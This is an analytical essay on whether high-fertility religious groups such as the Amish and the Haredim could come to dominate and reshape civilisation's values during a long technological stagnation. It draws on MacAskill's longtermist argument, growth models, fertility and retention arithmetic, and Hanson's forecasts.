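# Could high-fertility groups reshape civilisation's values during a long technological stagnation?

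## What does MacAskill argue?

William MacAskill, a Scottish philosopher at Oxford, cofounded effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good with limited money and time. His 2022 book *What We Owe the Future* argues for longtermism. As he explained to 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation he also helped to found, longtermists think improving the very long-run future should be one of the main moral priorities of the present. They reason that future people count morally, that there could be enormous numbers of them, and that people alive now can affect how their lives go.

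MacAskill sees two main ways of doing that. One is to keep civilisation going by lowering the risk of extinction or permanent collapse. The other, on which he puts unusual weight, is to improve the values that guide civilisation for as long as it lasts. In the online *End Notes* to What We Owe The Future, he guesses that the expected value of civilisation's survival is less than 1 percent of the value of the best future that people could feasibly achieve. He also thinks a surviving civilisation is more than 80 percent likely to reach value lock-in at some point, meaning that its values become fixed for a very long time. It would then matter a great deal who held influence at that moment, even if they held it only because their ancestors had large families.

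Chapter 7, which MacAskill researched with Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a young economist, concerns technological stagnation, a long period in which technology and income per person barely grow. Individual regions have stagnated before. Science in the Islamic world slowed markedly sometime between 1200 and 1400, though historians dispute the date and extent. According to A Happier World, a video channel that summarised the chapter, living standards in ancient Greece rose for about five centuries, then levelled off after 300 BC. In both cases, other regions later continued to advance. MacAskill worries about a global slowdown, in which there would be no other region to do so.

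Put as premises, the argument about values runs like this:

1. Technological progress slows to almost nothing everywhere.
2. The stagnation lasts for generations, perhaps for many centuries.
3. Meanwhile high-fertility groups (communities, usually religious, whose birth rates stay well above those of the societies around them) become a larger and larger share of humanity.
4. Growth eventually resumes, and the civilisation that resumes it has those groups' values.

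MacAskill's confidence varies across the four claims. He argues for the slowdown in detail but is much more tentative about the rise of high-fertility groups.

### Why growth might stop

Since the work of Robert Solow and Trevor Swan in 1956, growth economists have generally accepted that income per person cannot keep rising without new technology. More machines help for a while, but each extra machine adds less than the one before. New technology comes from research, but MacAskill claims that ideas get harder to find and that the number of researchers cannot rise forever.

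For the first, he relies on the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who estimated in 2020 that a given amount of research in the United States produced about forty-one times less progress than in the 1930s. MacAskill extends the comparison back to 1800 with a rough calculation of his own. Productivity at the technological frontier has grown at a roughly steady pace since then, while research effort has multiplied by 500 or more, so research must have become about 500 times less productive. As an example, he contrasts Einstein, who transformed physics in 1905 while working as a patent clerk, with the Large Hadron Collider, which took thousands of people and nearly $5 billion.

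MacAskill considers the objection that the statistics miss recent progress, since a free web search barely registers in GDP. He answers that older statistics missed at least as much, including the value of the telephone, electric light and running water. That is plausible, but he supports it with examples rather than by measuring both omissions.

The model behind the chapter is a semi-endogenous growth model, one in which technology comes from research effort and lasting growth needs a growing number of researchers. Write A for the level of technology and S for research effort. Then:

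growth rate of A = α × S ÷ A^β

Here α is a constant, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. When β is above zero, every advance makes the next one more expensive. Technology can grow at a steady rate only if S rises fast enough to keep up with A^β, which yields a simple rule:

long-run growth of technology = growth of research effort ÷ β

Bloom and colleagues estimate β at roughly 3 for the US economy as a whole. At that value, 3 percent annual growth in research effort produces 1 percent annual growth in technology, and each doubling of technology requires eight times the research effort (2 × 2 × 2). MacAskill uses a lower figure in the book, about 2. Aschenbrenner, aiming to be conservative, calculated it from US income per person, which grew by a factor of 3.7 between 1950 and 2014 while research effort grew by a factor of about 12. With β at 2, each doubling requires four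 times the effort, and 3 percent growth in research effort produces 1.5 percent growth in technology.

If research effort stops growing and holds steady, technological progress continues but slows. With β at 3, growth of 1 percent a year would fall to 0.25 percent after a century. In A Happier World's example, β is 2, so if one doubling of technology takes ten years, the next takes 40 and the one after that 160.

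The slowdown is worse if research effort shrinks by 1 percent a year from the same starting point. After a century, technology is growing by about 0.13 percent a year. It never exceeds about 1.6 times its initial level, because all future research adds up to a finite amount. Charles Jones, a Stanford economist and one of Bloom's coauthors, worked out this case in *The End of Economic Growth? Unintended Consequences of a Declining Population* (2020). He calls it the "empty planet" result, in which living standards level off while the population dwindles towards zero.

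Whether that case applies depends on birth rates. Demographers summarise these with the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have if her chance of giving birth at each age matched that year's rate for women of that age. It doesn't forecast how many children women will have, since birth rates change over a lifetime. Replacement fertility is the rate that keeps a population stable in the long run, about 2.1 children per woman where few children die. Most rich countries are already below this rate. A young population can keep growing for decades after its fertility falls below replacement, but eventually it shrinks.

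The decline can be fast. *Thinking of Tomorrow from Today*, Sillitto's review of the book, repeats its example that at 1.5 children per woman worldwide, humanity would fall to 100 million within five hundred years. The arithmetic holds up, because each generation would be about 71 percent as large as the last (1.5 ÷ 2.1). At that rate, a fall from ten billion to 100 million takes about fourteen generations, or a little over four hundred years. The economists Geruso and Spears (2023) have since examined depopulation more fully, and urge longtermists to study this slow route to a tiny population alongside the sudden disasters they usually study.

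MacAskill also offers historical evidence that more people means more ideas. About 12,000 years ago, rising seas cut several populations off from one another, including those of Eurasia, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. Drawing on the economist Michael Kremer, he notes that by 1500 the technological gaps between them had widened, with the larger populations ahead. This evidence is suggestive, but it covers only a handful of cases, and the regions did not start with equal technology because, as MacAskill concedes, people in Mesopotamia were already farming.

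### How long it might last, and who grows in the meantime

MacAskill does not expect stagnation to be permanent. A single society that restarted sustained progress would be enough to end it, and in What We Owe The Future he says outright that such a culture will eventually emerge. He reasons that a stagnant world would, by definition, lack artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do essentially all the intellectual work that people do. He thinks AGI is the tool that could freeze values for good, so without it he expects cultures to keep changing over thousands of years.

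To illustrate how long stagnation might last, he supposes a 90 percent chance that it lasts a couple of centuries and a 10 percent chance that it lasts ten thousand years. The expected length is then over a thousand years (0.9 × 200 + 0.1 × 10,000 = 1,180), and 1,000 of those years come from the 10 percent case. The estimate therefore depends heavily on a guess about that case, and someone who accepted these numbers would still think that stagnation would most likely end within a couple of centuries.

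MacAskill argues that stagnation might last a long time, partly because people already live, to a significant extent, in one global culture. If that culture turned against science, perhaps under a world government, there might be no dissenting society left to restart growth. Population decline would make a restart harder, because a small outlier society would have few researchers to work on very hard problems. He also raises the possibility of repeated catastrophes, each setting back recovery.

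MacAskill treats high-fertility groups as candidates for the outlier culture that escapes the general decline, but he is cautious about them. He first notes that modern secular culture has already drawn some of them towards its own norms. His example is the Mormons. In 1984 the sociologist Rodney Stark predicted that they would soon have a worldwide following comparable to that of Islam or Buddhism. MacAskill observes that Stark was relying more on conversions than on births. He then adds a point in favour of high-fertility groups from the political scientist Eric Kaufmann, who argues that growth through births often lasts longer because groups that gain converts quickly tend to lose members quickly too.

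MacAskill argues that economic self-interest would be unlikely to restore the world's population after a large decline. Rebuilding a large research workforce would take so many generations that a country would wait hundreds of years for its extra children to make it richer. People would have to want large families for some other reason. He leaves that reason open, but religious commitment is an obvious candidate. He doesn't predict anywhere in the notes that a particular group will come to dominate, but this argument is the best support in them for thinking that the parents of a recovered civilisation would be unlike the average person today.

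Birth rates are also only one way stagnation could alter values. In a passage that Sillitto quotes, MacAskill suggests that people in a stagnant world would have less economic reason to practise critical thinking and science, and that other values would spread instead, "such as those favouring hierarchy and conformity". This could happen even if every group had the same number of children. He is fairly confident that values would be different by the end of the stagnation, but different values would not necessarily be worse. He makes a similar point about a civilisation that collapses and recovers, writing that "very different values" would guide it.

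In the same chapter, MacAskill also worries that humanity could get stuck at a dangerous level of technology. Had progress stopped in the 1920s, people would have had no clean replacement for fossil fuels and would have burned them until they ran out. A civilisation that stalled a little beyond today's level might be able to engineer pandemics without being able to stop them, and each further century at that level would bring another chance of disaster. MacAskill notes that this risk is purely additional, since people would still face all the later dangers after growth resumed. The danger doesn't depend on anyone's values changing, and stagnation could transform a civilisation's values without causing a catastrophe. Evidence that today's technology is safe to live with for centuries would therefore answer the worry about danger but not the one about values.

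### How likely is stagnation?

In a note to chapter 2 of What We Owe The Future, MacAskill divides the paths the world could take before 2100 into four. He gives a 25 percent chance that global GDP keeps growing at 2 to 4 percent a year, 30 percent that it grows faster, 35 percent that it grows "somewhat slower, tending towards stagnation", and 10 percent that a catastrophe kills billions. Critics often cite the 35 percent as his estimate of the chance of stagnation this century, but the outcome he describes is milder than that word suggests.

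The slower path includes more than technological stagnation. It is defined by total output rather than output per person, so it would seem to include a world with 1.5 percent growth and a shrinking population, even though the average person there would be getting richer at a respectable rate. It also covers only this century and doesn't specify how long the slowdown would last. The 35 percent is therefore an upper limit on MacAskill's credence in true technological stagnation before 2100, and the notes give no probability for high-fertility groups taking over or for their values prevailing.

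He also writes that the uncertainty around his 35 percent figure is extraordinary, that others could reasonably hold very different views, and that he would probably disagree with several of his own figures by the time the book came out. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that he had "really changed" his view on AI timelines and took seriously the idea of human-level AI within three to five years. Since AGI could do the research that a shrinking population cannot, it is hard to see how he could still hold to 35 percent.

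Some longtermist critics prefer a range of 5 to 20 percent, counting as stagnation only growth in world income per person of under 0.5 percent a year. Part of the gap comes from this stricter definition. The critics also think the data on research productivity fluctuate too much to project the trend far ahead with confidence. They add that human cloning or genetic enhancement could increase the supply of exceptional researchers if some country broke the taboo, and that population growth has so far been a minor source of economic growth. US income per person rose by 2 percent a year over sixty years, and Jones attributes only about 0.3 percentage points of that to population growth. Much of the rest came from better education and from increases in the share of people in work and the share of workers in research. Only about 1 percent of Americans work in research now. If that share kept growing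 by 2 percent a year, it would take ninety years to reach 6 percent.

This last reason seems to me free of speculation about new technology, and it is a good reason to doubt that stagnation will arrive before 2100. It is weaker against the longer-run argument, because the share of people who do research can't keep rising forever to offset a falling population.

The philosopher Eric Schliesser (2022), in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, objects to using growth models over such long spans. He argues that growth theory is a young field, that small modelling mistakes matter more the further ahead one looks, and that a future leap in productivity need not have the same causes as the Industrial Revolution. He also criticises MacAskill's comparison of a depopulated world to Switzerland. MacAskill argues that if all new technologies came from one small country, progress would be very slow, however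 good its universities. Schliesser replies that this overlooks the gains from educating much of the world's population to Swiss standards. In the model, such gains raise the level of technology once without changing its long-run growth rate, but on that scale they could take generations to complete.

Schliesser describes Jones's work as a dressed-up version of the Solow–Swan model, which is a little unfair, since Solow and Swan took technological progress as given and Jones tries to explain it. The objection doesn't depend on the label, but it weakens some parts of the argument more than others. For any β above zero, progress fades to nothing if research effort shrinks forever, so errors in estimating β affect only the timing. The assumption that research effort will shrink forever is more vulnerable, because the model takes birth rates as an input and nobody can forecast them for the year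 2400.

Jones warned that his results "are not a forecast", as Schliesser points out, and listed ways in which they could fail. AI might produce the ideas, death rates might fall to zero, or evolution might favour high-fertility groups and so stop the population from shrinking. The groups that might change a stagnant civilisation's values could thus also end the stagnation, but the change in values would come first. A small group that keeps growing while everyone else declines can become the majority of a much smaller humanity long before there are again as many researchers as there are today.

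## Can high-fertility groups outgrow everyone else?

A group that attracts few converts grows only if enough of its children stay. Demographers call the share who do so the retention rate: the proportion of children born into a group who belong to it as adults. In the long run, a group grows through births alone if

children per woman × retention rate > about 2.1

If women in a community have 3 children on average and 80 percent of those children stay, the community grows, because 2.4 children per woman are more than enough to replace their parents. If only 65 percent stay, that number falls to 1.95 and the community shrinks. Its share of the population can still rise if everyone else is shrinking faster, so a group can come to dominate humanity even as its membership falls.

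Suppose a group of 2 million people has 6.5 children per woman and keeps 85 percent of them, while another 8 billion people have 1.6 children per woman. These numbers are illustrative, but close to those for the Amish and Haredi (ultra-Orthodox) Jews combined. The group multiplies by about 2.6 each generation (6.5 × 0.85 ÷ 2.1), while everyone else falls to 76 percent of their previous number (1.6 ÷ 2.1). The group's size relative to everyone else therefore grows by a factor of about 3.45 per generation. It starts out 4,000 times smaller, so it catches up after about 6.7 generations, or some 190 years if a generation lasts 28 years. Each side would then have about 1.3 billion people.

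With 3 children per woman and 80 percent retention, the group's size relative to everyone else grows by a factor of only 1.5 per generation, so parity takes about 20 generations, or 570 years. By then the group and the rest of the population would each have about 31 million people. The group would have grown fifteenfold, but it would have reached parity mostly because the rest of the population had nearly disappeared.

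This arithmetic ignores what happens to the children who leave. They join the majority, and if they adopt its birth rate, they both delay parity and limit how large the group's share can ever become:

| Children per woman | Retention | Years to parity, ignoring leavers | Years to parity, counting leavers | Group's eventual share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5 | 85% | 187 | 194 | 80% |
| 3 | 80% | 573 | 668 | 57% |
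| 3 | 70% | 854 | never | 36% |

A group can become a majority only if the number of children per woman who stay in it, minus the number who leave, exceeds the current majority's birth rate. In the bottom row, 2.1 children per woman stay and 0.9 leave. The difference of 1.2 is below the majority's birth rate of 1.6, so the group always remains a minority. A group with moderately large families therefore also needs high retention to become a majority.

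The example also leaves out converts, mixed marriages, shortages of land and any response from a worried majority. It assumes everyone else has 1.6 children per woman from the start, although the world average is still about 2.2. Its least realistic assumption is that birth rates and retention stay fixed for centuries.

### Will birth rates recover by themselves?

Some researchers expect high fertility to spread even without help from religious communities, because people partly inherit the tendency to have children. Twin and family studies in modern populations mostly find that genetic differences account for 20 to 40 percent of the variation in how many children people have. In *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, Collins and Page (2018) calculated how this would change the United Nations' population projections. In the UN's model, fertility in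 countries with low birth rates fluctuates around a long-term average. Collins and Page replaced that average with an equation that animal breeders use to predict how a trait changes under selection.

The equation predicts rising fertility because large families produce more of the next generation. If women average 1.8 children, and family sizes follow the Poisson distribution that Collins and Page assume (a standard model for counts), the average child comes from a family of 2.8 children. This gap of one child is the same whatever the starting average. The equation multiplies the gap by heritability, so a heritability of 0.3 raises fertility by 0.3 children per generation.

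This effect accumulates over a century. In their median projection, world fertility in 2095–2100 is 2.21 instead of 1.82, and world population in 2100 is 12.4 billion instead of 11.3 billion. Fertility rises to 2.46 in Europe and 2.67 in North America.

But nothing in the equation ever stops the rise or could have produced the past fall in birth rates. Collins and Page reply that the fall is already in the historical data and that they are modelling the recovery. They also acknowledge assuming that no new lifestyles or technologies will push birth rates down again, and they list several that might, including virtual reality. This is a big assumption, since the past two centuries produced one such change after another.

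Even if they are right, the result may not help MacAskill's argument. Genes for wanting children need not come with any particular religion, so a genetically driven recovery in fertility could draw on people throughout the population. It would also shorten the decline in numbers that is supposed to leave research short of people.

Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues, in *Intergenerational transmission is not sufficient for positive long-term population growth*, attack the inference from inherited fertility to a growing population. They model two types of women, one with high fertility and one with low. Write F for the number of daughters a high-fertility woman has, so that F = 1 is replacement, and p for the chance that each daughter is also the high-fertility type. If no daughters of low-fertility women switch to the high type, then

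high-fertility women after t generations = (p × F)^t × starting number

The high-fertility type dies out when p × F is below 1, even if F is above 1. This is the same growth condition as before, but counting only daughters.

In their worked example, daughters can switch from either fertility type to the other. High-fertility women have 1.2 daughters each and low-fertility women 0.33. Daughters of high-fertility women keep their mothers' type 80 percent of the time, and daughters of low-fertility women 75 percent of the time. Mothers and daughters therefore tend to have similar family sizes, a pattern others cite as evidence of a coming rebound, but the population still shrinks by about 1.3 percent per generation once the mix of types settles.

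With the same numbers, the high-fertility type settles at about three-quarters of the population. Arenberg and colleagues don't dwell on this because their subject is total population. Their result is a good argument against expecting inheritance to guarantee renewed growth, but high-fertility people could still become the majority and change the population's values.

Arenberg and colleagues' evidence that high fertility itself tends to fall is more damaging to that possibility. They used surveys from 48 mostly developing countries, which together have about 60 percent of the world's births, to compare how many children women born in different years had by age 30. The number fell in all but two countries. It also fell in every one of 16 groups of Indian women, divided by region, religion, schooling and whether they lived in towns or the countryside. In the United States, both religious and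 non-religious women born in the 1970s had about 20 percent fewer children over their lifetimes than those born in the 1940s.

However, these are broad categories, such as "rural Muslim women in southern India with some schooling", rather than communities that can expel members. We can learn little from the data about insular groups, which keep their own norms by limiting contact with the surrounding culture. Arenberg and colleagues accept that a group with high enough fertility and few enough people leaving could still drive long-term population growth.

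National records are consistent with the surveys. In *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, Geruso and Spears (2026) use cohort birth rates, which count the children that women born in a given period have over their lives, because delayed births can distort the total fertility rate. They find no rebound in places where cohort rates have fallen low. Rising childlessness and smaller families among parents have both contributed to the fall. Government incentives can have large effects on a single year's births while barely changing how many children women end up having.

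The United States is a partial exception. According to *The US Has One of the Highest Fertility Rates Among Peer Countries* (2026), completed family size fell from a peak of about 3.25 children for women born in the 1930s to about 2.0, barely below replacement, for those born in the 1950s, then recovered to about 2.2 for those born in the early 1970s.

The absence of rebounds is good evidence against a quick recovery like the one Collins and Page project, but weaker evidence against a slow takeover by a small group. In the 190-year illustration, the group would make up only about 2 percent of humanity after a century, and would have raised the world's average birth rate only from 1.6 to 1.7. Someone watching national statistics could miss the group's growth for several generations.

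### The religious have not inherited the earth so far

Kaufmann made the best-known case for such a takeover in his 2010 book *Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth?* He argued that religious people have more children than secular people, that fundamentalists have more than moderates, and that strict groups keep enough of their children in the faith for the difference to accumulate. His candidates included evangelical Protestants, Hispanic Catholics and Mormons in the United States, as well as the Amish, Haredi Jews and devout Muslims.

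A retrospective from about a decade later, with feedback from MacAskill and Aschenbrenner, supports the claim that religious people have more children but finds much less support for the claim about retention. Most of Kaufmann's American examples have held up poorly.

Kaufmann cited Rodney Stark's projection of 63 million Mormons by 2080, based on growth of 30 percent per decade. The church's count rose from 14.1 million in 2010 to 16.7 million in 2020, or about 18 percent. The church gained 121,000 new children in 2010 but only 94,000 in 2019, before the pandemic. In Utah, which is about two-thirds Mormon, fertility has fallen below replacement.

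Evangelical Protestants are declining most clearly among the young, where a group growing through births ought to be strongest. Kaufmann had hoped to find a committed core in the Quiverfull movement, whose members reject birth control. But the movement's own core numbered only tens of thousands in 2010. Even if it doubled every 18 years while the rest of the US population stayed constant, it would make up less than 1 percent of Americans in 2100. Even that growth looks unlikely, because the movement's leading organisation closed in 2013 after a scandal.

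The high fertility of Hispanic Catholics was partly a statistical artifact. Immigrants often have children soon after they arrive, which temporarily inflates the total fertility rate. In the 1990s and 2000s, that rate fluctuated between 2.6 and 3 for Hispanic Americans, but completed family size was between 2.2 and 2.6 children. Hispanic fertility has since fallen below replacement. Fewer than half of Hispanic teenagers now call themselves Catholic, and almost a third have no religious affiliation.

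Strict laws have not reliably kept birth rates up either. Saudi Arabia banned oral contraceptives in 1975 and kept restrictions in place until 1996, yet fertility fell steadily and is now at or below replacement.

France provides a much longer test. Secularisation in the mid-to-late 1700s seems to have started the country's fall in birth rates, as families in the more secular areas began having fewer children first. Religious families kept a fertility advantage for the next two centuries, but France still became one of the less religious countries in the world, because so many of their children stopped being religious that the extra births could not make up for the loss.

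The faster takeover in the illustration also takes about two centuries, so the French case is a serious objection to any forecast based on birth rates alone. But French Catholics were a large group who went to school and work with everyone else, so their history is less informative about a community whose children grow up speaking another language.

The global share of believers could still rise even while religion loses ground inside almost every country, because more religious countries tend to have higher birth rates. Several of the countries with the most non-religious people are in East Asia and have very low birth rates. South Korea's total fertility rate, for example, was 0.84 in 2020. Sub-Saharan Africa is very religious, and its population is growing quickly. PRB's *Beyond the Headlines* puts fertility across Africa at 4.1 children per woman, ranging from 1.2 in Mauritius to 6.0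 in Chad.

This effect is large, and over the next few decades it will matter far more than Amish growth. But it depends on birth rates having started to fall later in Africa than elsewhere. Fertility in sub-Saharan Africa dropped from 6.8 to 4.6 children per woman between 1980 and about 2020. If it keeps falling, Africa's share of the world's population will eventually level off. The change in the world's population will last, but no group will keep outgrowing the rest. How far and how fast African fertility will fall is perhaps the biggest uncertainty in any forecast of global religion.

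### The Amish and Haredi Jews

Two of Kaufmann's groups have kept growing rapidly. Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) estimates that 421,200 Amish lived in North America in June 2026, up 32 percent since 2017. It gives an average of five or more children per family, retention of at least 85 percent and a doubling time of about 20 years. The growth since 2017 implies a doubling time of about 22 years. At that pace, the Amish would need a little over two centuries to reach the present US population.

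Cory Anderson, a demographer at Penn State, used records covering roughly 90 percent of the Amish and found a total fertility rate of 6.1 children per woman. Stone and Anderson compared the community records with a US government survey and got just over six from both, which makes a large measurement error unlikely. About 85 percent of people born Amish stay Amish, and the proportion leaving seems to have fallen recently. Anderson found only 154 people who had joined in the past 70 or 80 years, so the population's growth comes almost entirely from births.

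Multiplying 6.1 by 0.85 gives about 5.2 children who stay, roughly two and a half times what growth requires, so the Amish could lose many more of their young people and still grow. Shrinking families are a more likely threat to their growth. *Population Growth and Fertility Patterns in an Old Order Amish Settlement* found that fertility in one settlement fell between 1924 and 2014, although its population still doubled in about 23 years. Farmland is also becoming harder to afford, and the Amish subgroups that farm least have the smallest families and the lowest retention. That is only a correlation, but it gives some reason to doubt that the Amish could multiply a hundredfold without changing.

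Haredi Jews are more numerous and don't need farmland. Most live in Israel, where researchers disagree about how many there are, partly because no official record shows who is Haredi. Regev and Miletzky (2026), in *State of Haredi Society Annual Report 2025*, identify them from government data on schooling, residence and other characteristics, and estimate that there are 1.31 million, or 12.9 percent of Israel's population. Cahaner and Malach (2025), in *Annual Statistical Report on Ultra-Orthodox (Haredi) Society in Israel 2025*, give 1.45 million, or 14.3 percent. Their fertility estimates are closer, at 6.2 children per woman for 2023 and 6.5 for 2021–2023, respectively.

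Regev and Miletzky estimate that 13.5 percent of young Haredim leave the community. At that rate, about 5.4 of the 6.2 children born to the average Haredi woman stay. After accounting for those who leave and the few who join, Regev and Miletzky calculate that the Haredi population is growing by 3.45 percent a year, enough to double in about 20 years.

Forecasts of the Haredi share of Israel's population have come down. An official Israeli projection had it reaching 32 percent by 2065. Regev and Miletzky now expect 23 percent if Haredi fertility stays at 6.2 children per woman, and 18 percent if it averages 5. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Haredim in Israel 2050* projects faster growth, to about 22 percent by 2050. In all these projections Haredim remain a minority in Israel for decades, and Israel has only about one in 800 of the world's people.

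Haredi fertility has also changed over time, rising from 4.8 children per woman in 1955 to 7.3 in 2003, then falling to 6.2 by 2020, where it has stayed. Regev and Miletzky suggest that cuts in child allowances contributed to the fall, along with housing costs and women's employment. If they are right about the allowances, Haredi family size depends partly on money from other taxpayers, and a group that relies on such money might find large families harder to afford as it approached a majority.

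Fertility also varies widely among Haredim. Hasidic women have 7.0 children on average, Sephardic Haredi women have 5.3, down from 6.9 twenty years earlier, and Haredi women in Tel Aviv have 3.4. Over several generations, the most fertile and most insular communities would make up a growing share of all Haredim, which could slow or even reverse the decline in average Haredi fertility. The same could happen among the Amish. Projections based on a single average fertility rate leave out this effect, so the long-run forecast might be too low as well as too high.

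Israel also shows why it is risky to predict too early which group will outgrow the others. Between 1970 and 1978, its Arab citizens had higher fertility than its Haredim, and some Israelis later worried that Muslims would one day outnumber Jews. Arab fertility then fell from a peak of 6.2 children per woman to 2.6 in 2022.

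## Would the values of the whole civilisation change, and for the worse?

A group could become the majority of humanity without giving civilisation its values. To do that, it would also have to keep its values while growing a thousandfold, and use its numbers to gain power over laws, schools and culture. The change would be a reason to fear stagnation only if the new values were worse than the old ones. MacAskill leaves most of this open, but Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, makes a much more definite forecast.

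### Hanson's forecast

Hanson starts from culture rather than research. He thinks societies used to improve through something like natural selection, because there were many separate cultures and those with harmful norms tended to fail. Over the past three centuries, most of those cultures have merged into one world culture, which changes quickly and faces little selection against harmful norms. Its members gain more respect from long schooling and successful careers than from parenthood, so birth rates fall almost everywhere. Hanson believes large enough payments to parents would reverse the fall, but he doubts that elites would accept the earlier marriages, shorter schooling and loss of gender equality that might come with higher birth rates.

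*Bow To Our Future Overlords* describes a future in which the economy shrinks as population falls, and loses the advantages of large markets. Innovation falls even faster, because ideas get harder to find and the remaining population is older. Meanwhile, insular groups like the Amish keep doubling until they outnumber everyone else. Rejecting new technology puts them at a disadvantage today, but the disadvantage would be much smaller in a world that produced little of it.

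In *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It*, Hanson expects this decline to start in about forty years and last several centuries. In *Four Culture Fixes*, he names the Amish and Haredim as the kind of people who would inherit the world. He lists things that might disappear, at least for a while, including democracy, pacifism, gender equality, sexual freedom, due process and open inquiry. He allows that human-level AI, a cure for ageing or a successful effort to raise birth rates could prevent all this.

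This goes well beyond MacAskill, who treats high-fertility groups as one possible way out of a stagnation that may never happen. Hanson sees the takeover as the default, with low birth rates both causing the stagnation and determining who comes out of it. He was more tentative earlier, in *The Insular Fertile Future*, where he noted that many young people leave high-fertility groups and allowed that the eventual winners might borrow heavily from today's culture.

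He advises people to work out which modern achievements the new majority would find useful by its own standards, and to make them simple enough for small communities to adopt. He also warns today's majority against forcing insular groups to assimilate. If those groups' birth rates fell as well, nobody would be left to stop the population decline, and humanity might die out.

In *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, one of Hanson's interviewers says the collapse of innovation is the weakest part of the forecast. Innovation has been so uneven through history that population seems unlikely to be the main cause. The interviewer cites Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who study cultural evolution and think that universities and other specialised institutions have made progress less sensitive to population size. Hanson replies that Boyd probably doesn't know the relevant economics. But even if the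 economists' model is right, better institutions could delay a slowdown for a long time, and a forecast that begins in forty years depends on the timing.

Hanson's main precedent is the rise of Christianity in the Roman Empire, which he thinks happened because Christians had more children. Rodney Stark, the sociologist whose forecast for the Mormons failed, argued that Christians did have higher birth rates. He attributed this partly to their opposition to abortion and infanticide, according to University of Washington Magazine's *UW professor hailed for his 'masterpiece of historical sociology'*.

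However, births alone can't explain growth as fast as Stark estimated. He supposed that there were 1,000 Christians in AD 40 and about 6 million by 300, which *Book Review: The Rise Of Christianity* translates into 40 percent growth per decade. At that rate, Christians multiplied by about 2.6 per generation, slightly faster than the Amish are growing now with modern medicine. So many Roman children died that women needed five or six births each to keep the population steady. To grow at Stark's rate without converts, Christian women would have needed at least thirteen. Most new Christians must have been converts, and from the fourth century emperors also supported Christianity. Rome is a good precedent for a tiny group taking over a civilisation, but the Christians did it by mixing with outsiders, which the Amish try hard to avoid.

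### Do growing groups keep their values?

A reader of *Bow To Our Future Overlords* objected that the United States could never hold 300 million Amish in small rural communities. The reader argued that either land would run short and families would shrink, or the Amish would move to cities and pick up their neighbours' habits. The journalist Kevin Drum makes a similar point in *I don't think the Amish are the future of America*: "Big and insular just isn't a stable combination." He compares the forecast of Amish growth to earlier American panics about Catholics, Hispanics and evangelicals.

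Hanson answers in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 213* that city life lowers fertility largely because it mixes people into the wider culture. A group large enough to fill its own towns might avoid that mixing. The Haredim are some evidence for this, since most prefer large cities, and Bnei Brak, a mainly Haredi city near Tel Aviv, has almost 200,000 people.

Hanson explains Amish pacifism in the same way. It keeps young men from serving alongside outsiders, so a group big enough to raise its own army divisions would no longer need it. If he is right, growth would change some of the group's values, and nobody can predict the values of an Amish civilisation from those of the Amish today. He also notes that these groups tend to split once a community grows much beyond a hundred people, and that they have trouble keeping doctors who train outside. He concedes that they would find it difficult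 to run a whole economy.

The Haredim have already changed a good deal. According to the Israel Democracy Institute, more of them are in paid work than in 2003, with especially large gains among women. More Haredi girls now take the national school-leaving exams and go on to university, while the share of boys taking the exams has stayed flat. Internet use rose from 28 percent of Haredim in 2008 to 49 percent in 2018, and reached about two-thirds during the pandemic.

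Drum attributes high fertility to keeping women at home and poorly educated. That doesn't fit the Haredim very well, because Haredi women have led the move into secular education and work. These changes haven't clearly reduced retention or, over the past decade, fertility. So far the Haredim have adopted a fair amount of modern life without assimilating into the majority, though their grandchildren may be quite different from them.

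The Amish are changing as they leave farming. They grow mainly by founding new settlements, usually of fewer than thirty households, and settlements founded before 1980 are growing less than a quarter as fast as those founded after 2000. As land becomes more expensive, more families will have to stay in older settlements and make their living from trades such as carpentry, which bring them into regular contact with outside customers. Hanson points out that the Amish have coped with founding new communities every generation for a century, so they can change, but they have always had cheap land nearby when they did so.

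The Amish may also become more distinctive. Henry Harpending and Gregory Cochran argue that young people who leave take with them the inherited traits that made them ill-suited to Amish life, so each generation is better suited to it than the last. They suggest that this process favours hard work, respect for authority and attachment to the community. That would slowly move the Amish towards the "hierarchy and conformity" that MacAskill worries about. The falling rate of departures fits their theory, but the rate would also have fallen if the outside world had become stranger to people raised Amish.

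A mixture of cultures therefore seems more likely than a simple replacement. Other readers have argued to Hanson that a habit of having large families can spread without the rest of the culture that produced it. He partly agrees, and told Rutt that the winners might be people who had copied much of what the Amish do without being Amish. He would like to see insular groups that are friendlier to technology, but he doubts whether anyone can design one, since people have often tried to invent a religion without the odd beliefs and have usually failed.

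### Do numbers become power?

Black South Africans were a large majority throughout apartheid, so numbers don't guarantee power. A small group can also have a lot of power if larger ones need its votes. Israel is the best place to see how a high-fertility group's size affects its power, and Hanson treats it as an early test.

When Israel was founded, the government excused about 400 full-time religious students from military service. The exemption mattered little then, but Haredim are now about an eighth of the population, and it has become one of the country's most bitter disputes. On 1 July 2026, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's coalition advanced a bill on Torah study with 61 votes, a bare majority of the Knesset. Haredi parties wanted the bill to protect the exemptions legally, and it was part of a wider deal that also covered kosher supervision (Ettinger, 2026, *Torah study bill advances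 as Haredi parties seek legal shield*). Two weeks later, while the army was short of soldiers, the Knesset temporarily banned the arrest of Haredi draft evaders. The High Court froze that law within a day (Bandel and Freid, 2026, *High Court freezes law shielding ultra-Orthodox draft dodgers from arrest*).

The Haredi parties hoped to become kingmakers in the October election, but Shas, the party of Sephardic Haredim, fell to six of 120 seats, according to Globes' *Count complete* (2026). Al-Monitor's *Israeli ultra-Orthodox party thuds from kingmakers to election losers* (2026) puts the loss at nearly half its seats and attributes it to voters' unhappiness with the party's alliance with Netanyahu. Shas has always attracted many voters who are not Haredi, so its seats don't directly measure the number of Haredim. Still, the party shrank while the Haredi population was growing quickly.

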